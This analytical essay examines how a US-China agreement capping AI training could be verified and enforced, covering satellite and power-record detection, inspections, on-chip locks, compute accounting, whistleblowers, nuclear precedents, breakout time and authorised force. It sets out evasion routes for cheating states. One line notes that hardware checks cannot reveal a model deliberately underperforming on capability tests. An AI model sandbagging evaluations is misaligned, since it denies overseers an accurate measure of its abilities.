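A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat, so it needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

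The two authors warn that the 10,000-chip figure rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But if a government deliberately hides a site, the authors cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

Electricity records have similar limits. Data centres use power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A utility would notice a load of 10 megawatts without knowing what caused it. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to make sure none had become a secret data centre.

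Satellites can already be used without anyone's permission, but they reveal little about the work inside a building. Getting power records requires the utility's cooperation, and in China the utility is usually a state company.

### On-site inspection

Inspectors in a data centre can count chips, install tamper-proof cameras and confirm that machines are switched off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says such inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed access, but most technical methods still needed years of research at the time. The International Atomic Energy Agency already runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras to check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

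Under MIRI's draft, each country would have 120 days to move its larger clusters into declared sites and register them, and would update the register every 90 days. If another country suspected an undeclared site, it could request a challenge inspection. Inspectors would enter within 24 hours of approval, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year.

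But the draft has a serious flaw, because it requires the Executive Council to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. Either the United States or China could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. Since there are only two members, a simpler solution would be to give each country a fixed number of inspections that the other cannot refuse.

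Inspectors could also see information unrelated to the agreement, including customers' data, military work and the design of unreleased models. The draft would let sensitive sites rely more on automated checks and admit fewer foreigners. This would protect secrets, but a government that wanted to hide a training run would probably choose such a site.

### Chips that report or limit their own use

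A chip could show roughly where it is by replying to coded messages from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. A chip could also be designed to stop working unless an authority renewed its licence, or a secure processor attached to it could record its memory and control which other chips it connects to.

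None of these on-chip mechanisms is ready for use against a hostile state. An owner who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues had seen no significant progress. They expected good on-chip mechanisms to take another two to five years, plus one or two years to retrofit chips that inspectors were already tracking.

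Such devices could reveal less than a human inspector would, perhaps only a chip's general location, but the owner would have to trust whoever controls the licence. A Chinese data centre full of American-designed chips would depend on the United States to keep running if Washington could refuse to renew the licence.

An agreement that capped models' measured capability would need a different kind of hardware check. Inspectors would have to know that the model they tested was the one the company used. A protected area on the chip could run the test and confirm the model's identity without revealing its weights. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined state. The hardware also wouldn't show whether the model was deliberately underperforming.

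### Telling training from ordinary service

During pretraining, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data to stay in sync, while a model that answers customers mostly receives and sends text. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones between groups, which would leave enough capacity for customers' text but too little for efficient large-scale training. Scher and Thiergart find this approach especially promising because it needs only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to code.

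Operators could also log everything their chips do. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the jobs to check the log, then add up the unexplained chip-hours. At the speed assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of them to rule out a single forbidden run. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, a forbidden run would take up 79% of the site's yearly chip-hours and would be hard to miss.

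To rerun the jobs, inspectors need a data centre that both governments trust not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster. This record would provide raw evidence for checking the log, but the method does not address undeclared chips.

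Newer ways of developing AI make the distinction less useful. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of the run attempting tasks, which looks much like ordinary service. A laboratory that uses thousands of AI agents for research may not be training anything. Scher and colleagues concede that verifying that nobody is creating a new model is much easier than verifying that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. That judgement looks weaker now that Anthropic says Claude writes most of the company's code.

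### Evaluators, whistleblowers and spies

A 90-day ban on using a new model in AI research would be almost impossible to check from outside. Someone with access to the laboratory's research logs could check it, and METR's staff at Anthropic may be able to. Scher and colleagues propose placing American and Chinese auditors in selected high-risk organisations and letting both governments interview researchers. The researcher's own country could have an official present at the interview.

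This approach reveals the most to a rival, because an auditor who understands a training method well enough to judge it can also describe it to a competitor. Each country could instead use its own auditors and let the other side check a sample of their work. That would protect more secrets, but a government that wanted to cheat could pressure its own auditors.

Governments would check compliance with the draft's research ban by tracking the people able to do the banned work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for an intelligence agency to track many of them. However, tracking people would miss work done by AI agents.

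Employees can report violations that satellites cannot detect. Under the draft, countries would void non-disclosure agreements that stopped people from reporting violations, forbid retaliation, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work for many kinds of limit, and governments could set them up quickly. But asylum helps only people who can leave the country. Whistleblowers who stayed would depend on the government whose cheating they had reported to protect them. A small secret project would also have fewer employees who might report it.

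The two countries would presumably go on spying on each other whatever they signed. The draft would have them promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote sensing, or hide activities from these systems. Sharing evidence with the inspectors could show the other side how a government obtained it, so each would probably keep its best sources secret.

### Two precedents from nuclear arms control

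In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were hard to detect from afar and hard to tell from earthquakes. Banning those too would have required inspections on the ground, but the Soviet Union offered no more than three a year and the United States wanted at least seven. Both countries went on testing underground.

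The first SALT agreement, signed in 1972, froze the number of launchers for strategic ballistic missiles. Missile silos are large and stay in one place, so each side could count the other's by satellite without entering its territory. Both sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

A cap on large training runs could be checked partly in the way the SALT limits on nuclear missiles were. Satellites can find most data centres big enough for frontier training, as they could find missile silos. But unlike a silo, a data centre can do permitted or forbidden work with the same chips, so someone also has to check what is running inside.

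A limit on AI self-improvement would be hard to verify, as was a ban on underground nuclear tests, which the 1963 test ban treaty left out. Automated research needs no distinctive building and looks like ordinary business from outside. If an agreement capped training but not automated research, laboratories would have a strong incentive to shift their effort into that research, much as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground.

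In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union partly solved the problem of verifying limits on underground nuclear tests by agreeing to cap them at 150 kilotons, which ruled out only the largest explosions, the easiest to detect. An AI agreement could similarly target large-scale automated research, since thousands of AI agents and their experiments need a lot of chips. If inspectors could read the logs, they could check a limit on the share of each data centre's computing that goes to capability research, like the AI Futures Project's 5%, though small-scale research would go undetected. Working out verification could also delay an AI agreement. The 1974 treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two sides had agreed on better verification.

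### Breakout time

To stop a violator, other countries have to notice the violation, decide what to do and act within the breakout time, which is how long the violator needs to gain the forbidden capability.

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country accused of cheating has five days to explain itself. If the accuser isn't satisfied and the council then approves an inspection, inspectors enter within another 24 hours. The process takes at least six days, twice as long as 10,000 chips need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

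MIRI deliberately set the limit below the level at which it expects models to be dangerous, which makes this less alarming. The same chips would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A low limit therefore gives more time to respond than a high one, but it is harder to check because it requires watching many small clusters.

Slow detection does less damage under a speed limit than under a halt. Suppose both countries had agreed to progress at 7 index points a year and one secretly continued at 14. After three months, that country would be less than two points above the agreed limit. Inspectors could take a while to catch the violation before it decided the race, unless the secret project had automated its own research and was speeding up.

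The draft also tries to prevent breakout by countries that leave openly. A departing country would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its larger clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and developed nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions.

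### Penalties short of force

Scher and colleagues propose increasingly severe responses to violations. The Executive Council could order closer monitoring, make a violator give up chips or call for sanctions. Countries could also freeze assets, ban travel or appeal to the UN Security Council. These steps might work against a small country, but the United States and China could each block a finding against itself in the Executive Council, and both have a veto in the Security Council.

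Countries could refuse to sell a violator more chips, but this would work slowly because its existing chips would last for several years. It would also hurt a country that imports chips more than one that makes its own, so it will have less effect on China as Huawei's chips improve. If chips needed regular licence renewals to keep working, the other side could respond faster. The draft mentions a more drastic option, letting the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's clusters. It also suggests placing important data centres in third countries, which could seize them. Either government might refuse to make its economy that vulnerable, especially once hospitals and banks depended on AI.

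If Washington or Beijing broke an agreement, the most credible penalty would probably be for the other to start racing again. This needs no council vote, and in the KU Leuven model it is the rational response to a rival that races, unless a government very strongly fears losing control. But it also harms the country that imposes it, because it brings back the danger that both had agreed to reduce.

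### Whether enforcement could start a war

As a last resort, the draft would authorise "Protective Actions" against anyone about to build superintelligence, including countries outside the agreement. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. Such a strike could start the kind of catastrophe the agreement was meant to prevent, since China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. The evidence about what a data centre was doing might well be ambiguous, and a government could also use the clause as a pretext for attacking a rival.

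Scher and colleagues reply that states already act against threats to their survival, regardless of treaties, and that explicit rules strengthen deterrence and make abuse harder. An attacker would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping. It could not annex territory, and the council would review the attack afterwards. Members would agree in advance not to treat a measured strike as aggression. Scher and colleagues also believe that an unrestrained race is more dangerous than the agreement.

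States do sometimes act this way without a treaty. But the examples cited include the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the 2025 strikes on Iran, and neither country had nuclear weapons. A nuclear power whose data centres had just been bombed would be unlikely to keep a promise not to retaliate.

Inspections partly answer the objection, because a government that can send people into a suspicious building has less reason to attack it. The case for authorising force also depends on the belief that a single violation could end in human extinction. An agreement that only slowed AI development and could survive a few months of cheating could leave out the clause authorising force.
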